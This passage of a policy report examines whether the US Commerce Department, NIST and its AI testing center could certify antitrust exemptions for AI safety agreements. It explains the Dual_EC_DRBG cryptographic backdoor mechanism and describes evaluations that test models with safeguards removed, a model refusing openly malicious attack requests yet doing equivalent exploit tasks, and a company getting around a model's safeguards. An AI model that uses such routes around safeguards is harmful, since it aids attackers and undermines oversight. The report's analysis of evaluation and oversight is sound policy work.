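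The next major review, by the Antitrust Modernization Commission, was less favourable. Congress had created the commission in 2002 to consider whether the antitrust laws needed updating. Sullivan, testifying for Commerce, said the department strongly supported the certificate programme and called the programme "invaluable" in promoting exports. He cited the many public comments the commission had received. One was *Immunities and Exemptions* (2005), from the Joint Export Trade Alliance, a coalition of users and others familiar with the law. Companies that benefit from an exemption have a reason to write in and defend it, while a foreign buyer who pays more because of it may never hear that an American commission is taking comments.

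When the commission reported to the President and Congress in April 2007, four of its twelve members wanted to repeal the Export Trading Company Act's exemption, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Scrap McCarran Commission Urges* (2007). One of them, John Shenefield, who had run antitrust enforcement under President Carter, said repeal "should not be delayed". The commission as a whole urged Congress to grant exemptions rarely, if ever, and only on compelling evidence that competition could not achieve an important social goal or that a market failure clearly required regulation instead. AI companies could argue that a race to release dangerous models is such a failure, but the commission had government regulation in mind, and a private agreement with a government certificate only partly substitutes for that.

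Commerce's export totals and GAO's interviews cannot show how the certificates affected prices. None of the House subcommittee's five questions to GAO concerned prices, at home or abroad. Even the effect on exports is uncertain, because many of the companies would have exported without a certificate. GAO thought it might be impossible to separate the Act's effect from those of exchange rates and foreign growth. The $20 billion a year that Commerce now reports therefore does not show that its 1982 prediction of $11 billion in *additional* exports came true.

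The official reviews did not compare the prices of certified exports before and after certification with those of similar uncertified goods, as a useful economic study would. Nor did they check whether American prices moved at the same time, which would suggest that cooperation abroad had spread to the home market. The closest they come is a judgement about the older export associations. In 1979 a national commission on antitrust law, which Gibbons quoted, recommended that Congress repeal the 1918 exemption. It had found that the associations had not materially increased exports in sixty years, and that their common feature was the "pursuit of traditional cartel activities". Some of these associations later came under the new certificates, but the 1979 judgement predates Commerce's review, so it cannot show whether that review made them any less like cartels.

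### What the record can tell us about AI agreements

The certificate programme has produced few public disputes, which is some evidence in Commerce's favour. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a harmful certificate would have led to a complaint. Foreign buyers bear much of the likely cost, and the four standards do not protect them. American competitors can complain, but Horizons and Kenchem missed a comment period of less than three weeks and then lost in court because their evidence came too late. Others in their position may have decided not to try. Commerce could have produced this record by reviewing every application carefully, or by approving mostly harmless agreements for companies that hardly needed certificates.

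Some of Commerce's experience would be useful for AI. It has decided applications under a deadline, and it knows how to let competitors cooperate on one subject while forbidding them to discuss another. If several developers wanted to exchange reports of attacks on their models, a certificate could require a lawyer at each meeting and a full record, and forbid discussion of prices, customers or release dates. These conditions closely resemble those in the Chlor/Alkali certificate. They would also suit an agreement to use common tests, provided each company decided for itself what to do with the results.

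A coordinated delay restrains the American market itself, so it does not fit this pattern. If Commerce imposed a condition removing that restraint, no agreement would be left to certify.

The reasoning behind the Chlor/Alkali certificate would also favor AI safety agreements that do little for safety. Commerce accepted the venture largely because its members had a small share of the market, so American customers could buy elsewhere. A delay among AI developers with 14 percent of the market would do little for safety, because developers with the other 86 percent could carry on. An agreement that included more of the leading developers would be more useful but would leave customers with fewer alternatives. Commerce has never had to make that trade-off in the export programme.

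A safety application would also make Commerce more dependent on what the companies chose to tell it. Katz noted that it was odd to rely on applicants to identify the antitrust concerns in their own plans, since anyone who meant to abuse a certificate would be unlikely to volunteer them. In the chemicals case, the staff could at least check the companies' account against published industry data and interviews with other producers. Developers that wanted to delay a model would cite its dangers, and much of the evidence would come from tests of a system that few people outside the company had used.

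## What NIST's record in setting standards shows

Anyone certifying a safety agreement would have to check technical claims made mostly by the applicants. Within Commerce, NIST has the longest experience of such work. It sets encryption standards that governments and companies use worldwide, and it approves products that follow them. It also made one serious mistake, and the review that followed explains how another agency came to influence its decisions.

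### A measurement agency with little power to command

The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) describes NIST as a science, engineering, technology and measurement laboratory. NIST keeps the national standards of measurement, develops test methods and helps industry turn discoveries into products. Congress gave it no general power to regulate companies. In its work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids, NIST may not require a specific solution, and no government agency may use what companies tell NIST for that work to regulate them. Companies can be frank with NIST partly because it cannot punish them. AI developers might become more guarded with Commerce's technical staff if the department gained the power to refuse their agreements.

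NIST works mostly through voluntary consensus standards, which private bodies write and companies choose to adopt. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use these standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the President, uses Circular A-119, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, to set out what a body that writes these standards must do. The body must admit interested parties and prevent any single interest from dominating. It must also hear procedural appeals and give people time to review drafts. Its decisions require general agreement but not unanimity.

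These conditions would help a certifier judge common tests. A test that three large developers wrote among themselves would probably fail the conditions, because smaller rivals and customers had no part in writing it.

The circular offers less help with coordinated delay. It tells agencies to consider antitrust law, among many other laws, when they use a standard, but it leaves decisions about acceptable risk, and about balancing risk against cost, to regulatory agencies. A standards body could agree on how to measure whether a model can break into computer networks, but how good a model must be at this before competitors stop work on it is a decision about acceptable risk. OMB also expects agencies to scrutinise a standard more closely when it rests on factors less objective than measurement, as a threshold for stopping work would.

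Commerce can make standards compulsory in one area, federal information systems. The Secretary of Commerce sets these standards based on NIST's work. National security systems have separate rules. Private companies have to follow the Secretary's standards only if they want to sell to the government, but NIST says many companies in the United States and abroad have adopted them anyway.

### An open competition

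NIST has chosen several encryption methods through open competitions. In December 2016 it invited cryptographers everywhere to propose methods that could withstand attacks by future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. It published 69 complete submissions, and anyone could try to break them.

Researchers broke some candidates late in the process. Rainbow, a method for digital signatures, had reached the final round when Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, published an attack in February 2022 that could recover a secret key for one version in about a weekend on a laptop. That July, NIST kept SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, for further study. Within weeks, two researchers in Leuven broke one version in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST standardised neither method. It issued its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, nearly eight years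 after the call.

Capable designers had missed these flaws, and more than four years of official review had not revealed them. Outsiders found them because NIST had published every detail of the methods and because breaking a leading candidate makes a cryptographer's reputation.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST adopted the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 without such a competition. A generator of this type stretches a short random seed into a long stream of bits, which software uses to make encryption keys. If an attacker can predict the stream, the encryption offers little protection.

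Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a whole number gives another point. The multiplication is easy, but working out the number from the two points is practically impossible. At each step the generator held a secret number, s. It calculated the point sQ, dropped 16 bits from that point's horizontal coordinate, and output the rest. It also calculated sP, whose horizontal coordinate became the secret number for the next step.

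Suppose whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = dQ. An eavesdropper with d could take one block of output, try all 65,536 values of the missing 16 bits and recover sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, which yields the generator's next secret number. The eavesdropper could then predict all of the generator's later output. Nobody without d could do this, so the generator would look secure to everyone else.

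*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review by the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes NIST's own account of how the generator became a standard. NIST had worked on it with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects government communications. Both belonged to a private committee that writes standards for the financial industry. The NSA contributed Dual_EC_DRBG, while NIST's staff concentrated on other designs, which used a branch of cryptography they knew better.

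During the drafting, cryptographers raised concerns about the possible backdoor and about a slight bias in the output, which made some values more likely than others. Fixing the bias would have required the generator to withhold more bits. That would also have made the backdoor impractical, because an eavesdropper would have had too many values to try.

NIST and the committee responded by adding a method for generating different points, which would have removed the danger for anyone who used it. But they still recommended the original points, and a product had to include them to pass NIST's validation. The Defense Department already used the generator, and NIST thought a backdoor unlikely. NIST later told the reviewers that it had asked itself, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" It should have asked whether to adopt an algorithm that could have one, which it could have answered from the mathematics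 alone, without judging the NSA's honesty.

Questions about the generator resurfaced in September 2013, when newspapers reported on secret documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. That autumn, NIST advised the public to stop using the generator, according to a timeline by NIST cryptographer Kelsey (2015). By the time of the review, more than 50 NIST-validated products included it, and some versions of a widely sold encryption library used it by default.

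The public record covered only part of the NSA's role. NIST acknowledged that it had not published all of the NSA's comments on draft standards. It also left out the names of some NSA contributors because clearing them with the NSA took too long. Even during the review, the NSA checked its correspondence with NIST before the experts could read it, and nobody from the NSA attended the experts' main meeting.

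NIST's director had asked the agency's advisory committee to carry out the review, and the committee recruited seven experts from universities, companies and a standards organisation. They were asked to examine only NIST's process, not the NSA's, so the review could not settle whether the NSA had kept d. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) reported that the experts blamed NIST's lack of expertise in some areas of cryptography and its excessive trust in the NSA. The security news site Threatpost reported that they also thought NIST should have paid more attention to outside criticism.

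The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, involve more outsiders and hold open competitions where appropriate. It wanted NIST to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. It also asked NIST's managers to seek changes to the required cooperation with the NSA wherever it hindered NIST's independence. The managers could not make all such changes themselves, because a 2002 statute obliges NIST to consult the NSA.

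NIST removed the generator from a new draft of the standard in April 2014. In its reply to the committee, NIST (2015) promised to disclose all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It put another $6 million into cryptography and related security work, and began to revise its memorandum of understanding with the NSA. It also created an appeals process, but only for complaints that it had failed to follow its procedures, not for objections that a standard was technically unsound.

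To its credit, NIST answered the experts' questions openly and admitted its error. But critics had identified the danger before the standard came out, and NIST changed course only after a leak seven years later. The generator had also passed through a private standards committee of the kind that Circular A-119 favours. An open procedure doesn't ensure that officials will act on a valid objection.

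### Laboratories and the validation queue

NIST comes closest to certification in the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which it started in 1995 and runs with Canada's cybersecurity agency. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that performs its encryption. Federal agencies generally have to buy validated modules, so vendors have a strong reason to apply.

NIST leaves the testing to private laboratories. Its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program assesses whether a laboratory is competent to do a particular kind of test. A vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module against NIST's written requirements. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the next steps. The laboratory sends in its evidence with a signed letter recommending validation. Reviewers in the validation programme question the laboratory and may ask for more tests. If they are satisfied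 after a final check, they issue the certificate.

Commerce could use a similar arrangement for AI, with independent laboratories running the tests and officials deciding what the results justify. But the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. Officials have to correct for this in their review, which takes time.

On 30 November 2026 the programme had 181 modules in process, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, which names 172 of them. Reviewers were examining 69, and another 65 were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments or resubmit its documents. Only 13 were waiting for a full review to begin, and nine of those had waited less than five weeks. The other four, all storage devices from SK hynix, had waited since 2025.

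The queue was longer in September 2025, when Lawlor (2025), of the testing firm Lightship Security, counted 236 modules and estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff. sec-certs' *Modules In Process*, a daily record of the list, shows 191 to 201 modules in late August and early September 2026.

The full process can take years. In April 2026, *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, a page by the consultancy ABI Research, still estimated 18 to 30 months, with close to two years before review could begin. NIST's November list suggests that most vendors now wait much less. For example, Archer's (2026) *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* announced that the software company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May 2026. By 18 November the reviewers had sent their comments and were considering the laboratory's response.

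NIST shortened the queue partly by changing how it reviewed modules. It began accepting modules under its current security standard in 2022, but only 19 had completed validation by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST then allowed provisional validation for modules that vendors had submitted before 2024. By October 2025 it was also planning narrower reviews for some simpler modules, Lawlor wrote. These changes may have been sensible, but they show that a backlog puts pressure on a small staff to check less.

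Approval of a coordinated delay could not take even six months, because a developer might finish and release the model in that time. Commerce's export office has to decide within 90 days, but it doesn't test the goods.

Validation shows that a module meets a standard, but not that the standard is sound. Products containing Dual_EC_DRBG passed because they followed the standard. A certificate that AI developers had passed a common test would likewise be worth little if the test missed the important dangers.

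### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's best-known work on AI policy is a voluntary guide for organisations that want to identify and reduce the risks of the AI systems they build or use. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency asked the public for information, held several workshops and published drafts for comment before releasing the guide on 26 January 2023.

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, which largely promoted the industry, and used it to tell NIST to revise the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 the framework's online edition still described the revised version as "in progress". NIST's topic page on AI, by then titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework on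 30 September 2026. NIST may have been rewriting other parts at the same time, so the delay does not show that it was resisting the order.

The order determined which harms federal advice on AI should mention, and elected governments make such choices all the time. The order did not ask NIST to change a measurement. The framework is also voluntary, so a developer worried about misinformation can still test for it.

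A certifier of safety agreements would have to make the same kind of choice, with greater consequences. Suppose several developers agreed to hold back a voice-cloning model until they could prevent people from using it to spread false election news. Officials under an instruction like the one of July 2025 might conclude that the agreement reduced no risk they were allowed to consider and refuse to certify it, while officials under another president might certify it on the same evidence.

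### What would carry over to certification

NIST could contribute much to certification. Its staff know how to tell whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and they have long experience releasing drafts to the public and working in groups with broad membership.

Commerce would find it harder to reproduce the openness that exposed the flaws in Rainbow and SIKE, because developers keep unreleased models secret for commercial reasons and sometimes for safety. Unless the center's own tests could make up for that secrecy, Commerce would depend on the applicant's knowledge much as NIST depended on the NSA's.

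NIST has little experience weighing lost competition against reduced risk. It has sometimes put commercial considerations ahead of technical merit, but that is a different kind of judgment. For example, NIST told the 2014 reviewers that it had chosen GCM, a widely used encryption method, largely because patents complicated the use of alternatives that were probably more robust and even more efficient. Many companies could use GCM, and NIST's choice did not stop any of them from competing.

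If four developers agreed to postpone a model for six months, officials would have to estimate what customers lost by waiting and how far the delay lowered the chance of a serious accident. NIST's engineers could help estimate the change in accident risk. Antitrust economists at the Justice Department or the FTC would be better at estimating customers' losses. Neither group could determine from its expertise how much added safety would justify those losses.

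It is also uncertain whether NIST can resist outside direction, and more expertise would solve only part of the problem. The NSA had influence over Dual_EC_DRBG because it knew more than NIST's staff and because the public could not see all of its advice. Hiring cryptographers and publishing comments should reduce such influence, and NIST promised to do both. But the White House changed the AI framework through a public order, and better engineers would not have let NIST, an executive branch agency, refuse it. Congress could limit such orders over certification by stating in the statute which risks count and letting courts set aside decisions that ignore those risks.

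## What the center's testing of AI models shows

Officials cannot check a developer's claims about an unreleased model from published information alone. Commerce can partly check them because five large American developers have agreed to let the center test their models before release. But the agreements are voluntary, and the White House has intervened several times in the center's work.

### The testing agreements

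The center signed its first two agreements in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised, in a memorandum of understanding, to give the center access to major new models before and after public release. The companies and the center would also study how to measure models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The center planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close cooperation with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

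No statute required the tests or the agreements. The Biden administration had set up the institute after a 2023 executive order, and NIST described the tests as building on that order and on voluntary commitments developers had made to the White House. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the agreements stayed in place.

Both companies later renegotiated their agreements. In May 2026 a spokesperson said the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new terms reflect directions from the Commerce Secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan, which also told NIST to revise its risk framework. NIST did not list the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies gained or lost rights.

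Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before and after release, as well as joint research. Developers frequently give the center versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. This matters because a model that refuses to write a computer attack may still be able to write one, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

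Neither announcement includes the text of an agreement or explains what the center must keep secret, how long the arrangement lasts or how a company can end it. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) writes that developers can withdraw at any time. That is a reasonable reading of a voluntary agreement, although the agreements might require notice.

The center's own position is not much firmer. Congress has not written the center's duties into law, so a new administration could close it or change its purpose without congressional approval. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the center lacks permanent legal standing, and America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* makes the same complaint from the political right.

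On 11 May, the page where Commerce had posted the May announcement showed an error message, and the link later led to the center's general website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The reason for the removal is less certain. A Wall Street Journal article of June 2026, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cites unnamed people who said that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed a new executive order. Nothing suggests that the agreements lapsed, and the center continued to test models.

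### What the center has published

By 5 May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, including some of advanced models that had not been released. NIST did not list the evaluations or say how many took place before release. The figure is evidence that developers hand over their models, but it doesn't show how thorough the tests were or whether any company changed a model because of them.

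The public can examine only a few of the center's reports. Those from September 2025 to July 2026 include two on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, two on the Kimi models of its competitor Moonshot AI and one on GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai in Beijing. These are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it independently. (For the newer Kimi model, the testers began before Moonshot had released the weights.)

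CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how the center works. Its staff downloaded the model and ran it on their own cloud servers. They first reproduced two of the results that Z.ai had published, to make sure that they had set the model up correctly. Then they gave it nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics, and compared its scores with those of other models, including two from Anthropic (Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.5). Some of the scores, in percent, were:

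| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a web browser's engine | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: difficult security puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
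| SMT 2025: advanced school mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

The center combines such results using item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had answered questions of different difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. The staff find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then convert the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve the task about 91 percent of the time.

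On this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had ranked its model's coding ability between that of two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the center found that it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The center had written that test and never published it, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers.

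The staff also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But it never refused to work on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of attack without a stated harmful purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The center added that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards entirely.

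The center tests models carefully. For its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to a set of tests in advance, so its staff could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look weak. The center found the model about eight months behind the American leaders, compared with about two months by DeepSeek's own figures. It also reported that the model cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, a result that favoured DeepSeek.

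The method has limits. All the models score above 90 percent on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics tests, so those tests barely separate them. A single ability score can also hide a dangerous ability in one subject if the model is ordinary in most others, which is presumably why the center calculates a separate score for cybersecurity. Results also depend on the setup. For example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent when the staff did not use a prompt supplied by Z.ai.

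UK AISI provides a partial outside check on the center's findings. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its own cyber tests because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, which fits the center's view of GLM-5.2. UK AISI and the center then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

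Published criticism has mostly concerned what the center leaves out and how politicians use its results. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the center had stopped reporting on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had directed it to. The stated scope of the GLM-5.2 report supports his complaint, since it covers capabilities, security and safeguards but not censorship or propaganda. A post on the social network Damus quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as presenting the Kimi K3 result as proof of American leadership, and objects that the tests were preliminary and few. The institutes had called the assessment preliminary, so the criticism applies more to Lutnick's use of it than to their work.

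### What it has published about American models

The center's reports on Chinese models use American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment names the American models and gives their scores on every capability test, along with results for some of them on resisting misuse. It shows how well GPT-5.5 can attack a browser engine, for example, but not whether the center thought OpenAI was ready to release it. The Kimi K3 report refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

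The center has been more open in the past. The American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, according to EA Crux Project, an online reference site. Longterm Wiki mentions another joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, from about the same time.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI discovered but none that the American center did, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Those reports therefore contain no public example of the center finding a flaw that a developer then fixed. The center may have sent its findings privately, or it may have tested for other things.

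The center's access to models and its official tasks could explain the difference in treatment without favouritism. The center can download a Chinese open-weight model and publish what it likes about it, but it sees an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. A developer embarrassed by the center's findings might refuse access to its next model. The center's official tasks also include tracking foreign competition, so reports on Chinese models are part of its job.

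As a certifier, though, the center would be examining American applicants. It has publicly contradicted DeepSeek and Z.ai about their models, but the published record contains no comparable case involving an American developer whose cooperation the center needed.

### The halt in publication

In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of any country's models while they put a new executive order into effect, according to the Journal article in the Hindustan Times. The center continued to test models internally.

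President Trump had signed the order on 2 June. According to Budd (2026), it told the Treasury and two security agencies, including the NSA, to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director may decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

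Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked officials to let the center publish its research where possible so that developers and outside researchers could build on it.

Despite the halt, CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. Officials may have lifted the ban or made exceptions for Chinese models. On 13 August, Khanna (2026) wrote to ask Lutnick why the center had removed the May announcement and why it could not publish its assessments. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. The article dated Congress's questions to August, although Budd had raised the matter in June.

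Secrecy can be justified. A detailed account of how a model breaks into software could help attackers, and developers have trade secrets to protect. But a certifier would need to show its evidence to somebody. The export programme lets competitors comment on an application and challenge the result in court. If the main evidence for a coordinated delay were a classified cyber test, a smaller developer who thought the danger exaggerated would have little information with which to contest it. Commerce itself might depend on the NSA's account of the test, much as NIST once depended on the NSA's advice about a random number generator.

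### Money and staff

Reports of the center's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress provides $10 million a year, the figure the Associated Press gives. Transformer explains that the center also has a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Adding half the loan to the money from Congress gives about $15 million for 2026, the figure Sexton uses.

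UK AISI has a much larger budget than the center and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times the center's appropriation, and Transformer puts it at almost six times the center's total with the loan. Both comparisons imply a budget between $80 million and $90 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated in May 2026 that the center would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the AI Action Plan's tasks on preparing the government for AI. Certifying agreements was not among those tasks, so it would cost extra.

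The center's staff is small but well regarded. Transformer says it includes some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. OpenAI has asked the government to give the center more resources. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the center could do sophisticated testing and had good relationships with the leading companies. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called the center the "right institutional home" for such work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

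Developers can see the center's tests, so their praise is good evidence that the center is competent. It is weaker evidence that the center would be a strict certifier, because companies have reason to prefer an evaluator that works with them voluntarily to one that can stop a release.

### Leadership and supervision

The center had three heads between April and July 2026. Commerce first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, who was out within four days. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction while he was completing his entry formalities. The Journal reported that the White House had abruptly asked him to resign and some officials blamed the administration's dispute with Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon had labelled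 the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

Officials had some reason to worry about a director with close ties to a company he would be testing. But Burns had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job, Tom's Hardware noted. People who understand advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them, and some later return. Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, left after Trump's inauguration and then joined Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. A certifier would need rules on shareholdings and on who must step aside from a case. But removing a director because the White House has quarrelled with his former employer would warn his successor to consider the White House's view of a company.

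Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment as temporary, and that Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks. But Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out. In November, the Associated Press found that the center had no permanent director.

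The White House also took a more direct part in running the center. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information, a technology news site, that three of the center's senior staff would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Lutnick had invited both White House officials to help manage the center six months earlier. A White House official said that coordination with Commerce had been poor and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

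The Associated Press gave a looser description on 8 November, citing two former officials who said the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources and may describe different stages of the same change. The center is still officially part of NIST, but its staff may answer to people who have no formal responsibility for its findings.

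### The case for closeness to the White House

Some people welcome the change. The Associated Press reported an argument that working near the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Events in June 2026 support the prediction of more attention.

On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier evaluations. The center seems to have tested the model only days before the directive, but Transformer found little sign that the test results affected the decision. Commerce formally imposed the restrictions, while a group of officials and business leaders with access to the president fought over what to do. The government eventually lifted the restrictions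 without explaining what had made the model safe.

In August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Sexton asked whether the administration would have treated a similar OpenAI model the same way. Officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation. But the episode involved the department that would certify safety agreements, and it had its own testers' results available when it acted.

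If the center's leaders had been in the room, they might have explained what the tests meant. Like the center, UK AISI has no regulatory powers, but according to Transformer it has more influence across government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

Access to powerful people helps an adviser, whose findings are useful only if those people listen, but it can harm a certifier. A certifier also has to convince excluded competitors and customers that it would have made the same decision about a company the president disliked. Commerce could separate the two roles by letting the center's staff brief the White House on a model's dangers but forbidding anyone at the White House to discuss pending applications with them. None of the reported arrangements includes such a rule.

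### What the center could check for a certifier

Suppose three developers asked Commerce to certify a six-month delay because their next models could break into company networks without human help. The center could test that claim by running each model in the simulated network it used for Kimi K3 and counting how often the model completed the attack. This would be much better than relying on the developers' own account.

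The staff would have to adjust their methods because developers seeking permission to delay a release would want their models to look dangerous. Normally, a developer about to release a product wants it to look safe. Testing without safeguards shows the most a model can do, which would help the applicants' case. The center would need to repeat the tests with the planned safeguards to find out whether a delay was necessary. It would also have to judge how closely the simulation resembles reality, since the simulated network has no defenders and contains a deliberate route for the attacker.

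Models from developers outside the agreement would be harder to test. If a fourth company had a similar model and did not join, the delay might achieve little. To estimate the delay's effect, officials would want to test that company's model too. They could not compel the company to cooperate, and it would have little reason to volunteer if it hoped to gain from its competitors' delay.

The center would also need access to the models after Commerce had issued the certificate, because safeguards might improve faster than the applicants expected and remove the reason for the delay. Under the present agreements, a developer could stop supplying models at that point and keep its antitrust protection. Congress could prevent this by making continued testing a condition of the certificate. But the White House could still replace the center's director or stop the center from publishing results that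 showed the delay was no longer needed.

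## Commerce's stake in the success of American AI companies

Even without White House pressure, Commerce would have reasons to favour some applicants. It promotes American AI abroad and licenses exports of the chips that AI runs on. It has also acquired a financial interest in at least one chip maker.

### The duty to promote

Howard Lutnick announced the center's new name and purpose in June 2025, in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He blamed earlier officials for censoring and regulating in the name of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. These are different jobs, because an evaluator may have to report that a product is dangerous, while someone enhancing the product wants it to succeed. Lutnick also said that AI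 systems must still meet national security standards, so he was not telling the center to ignore danger.

The center's duties include finding weaknesses in American and foreign systems. But the list of duties mentions backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" only for adversaries' systems. An American model could also behave covertly, and its developer might want a delay for that reason.

The center's duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad could also conflict with certification. Suppose Commerce certified a six-month delay because a type of model could break into company networks. It would have to explain why the danger justified the delay, and French officials could cite that explanation when they restricted an American model already on sale. Commerce could reply that this regulation was necessary. But its staff could avoid the problem by refusing the certificate,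 or by giving vague reasons for granting it.

Nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the White House's AI Action Plan involve Commerce, according to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a new research laboratory. The department's tasks include promoting AI exports, but also identifying security risks and supporting research on how to control AI models. The share therefore shows how much the plan depends on Commerce, but it doesn't measure how strongly the plan favours the industry.

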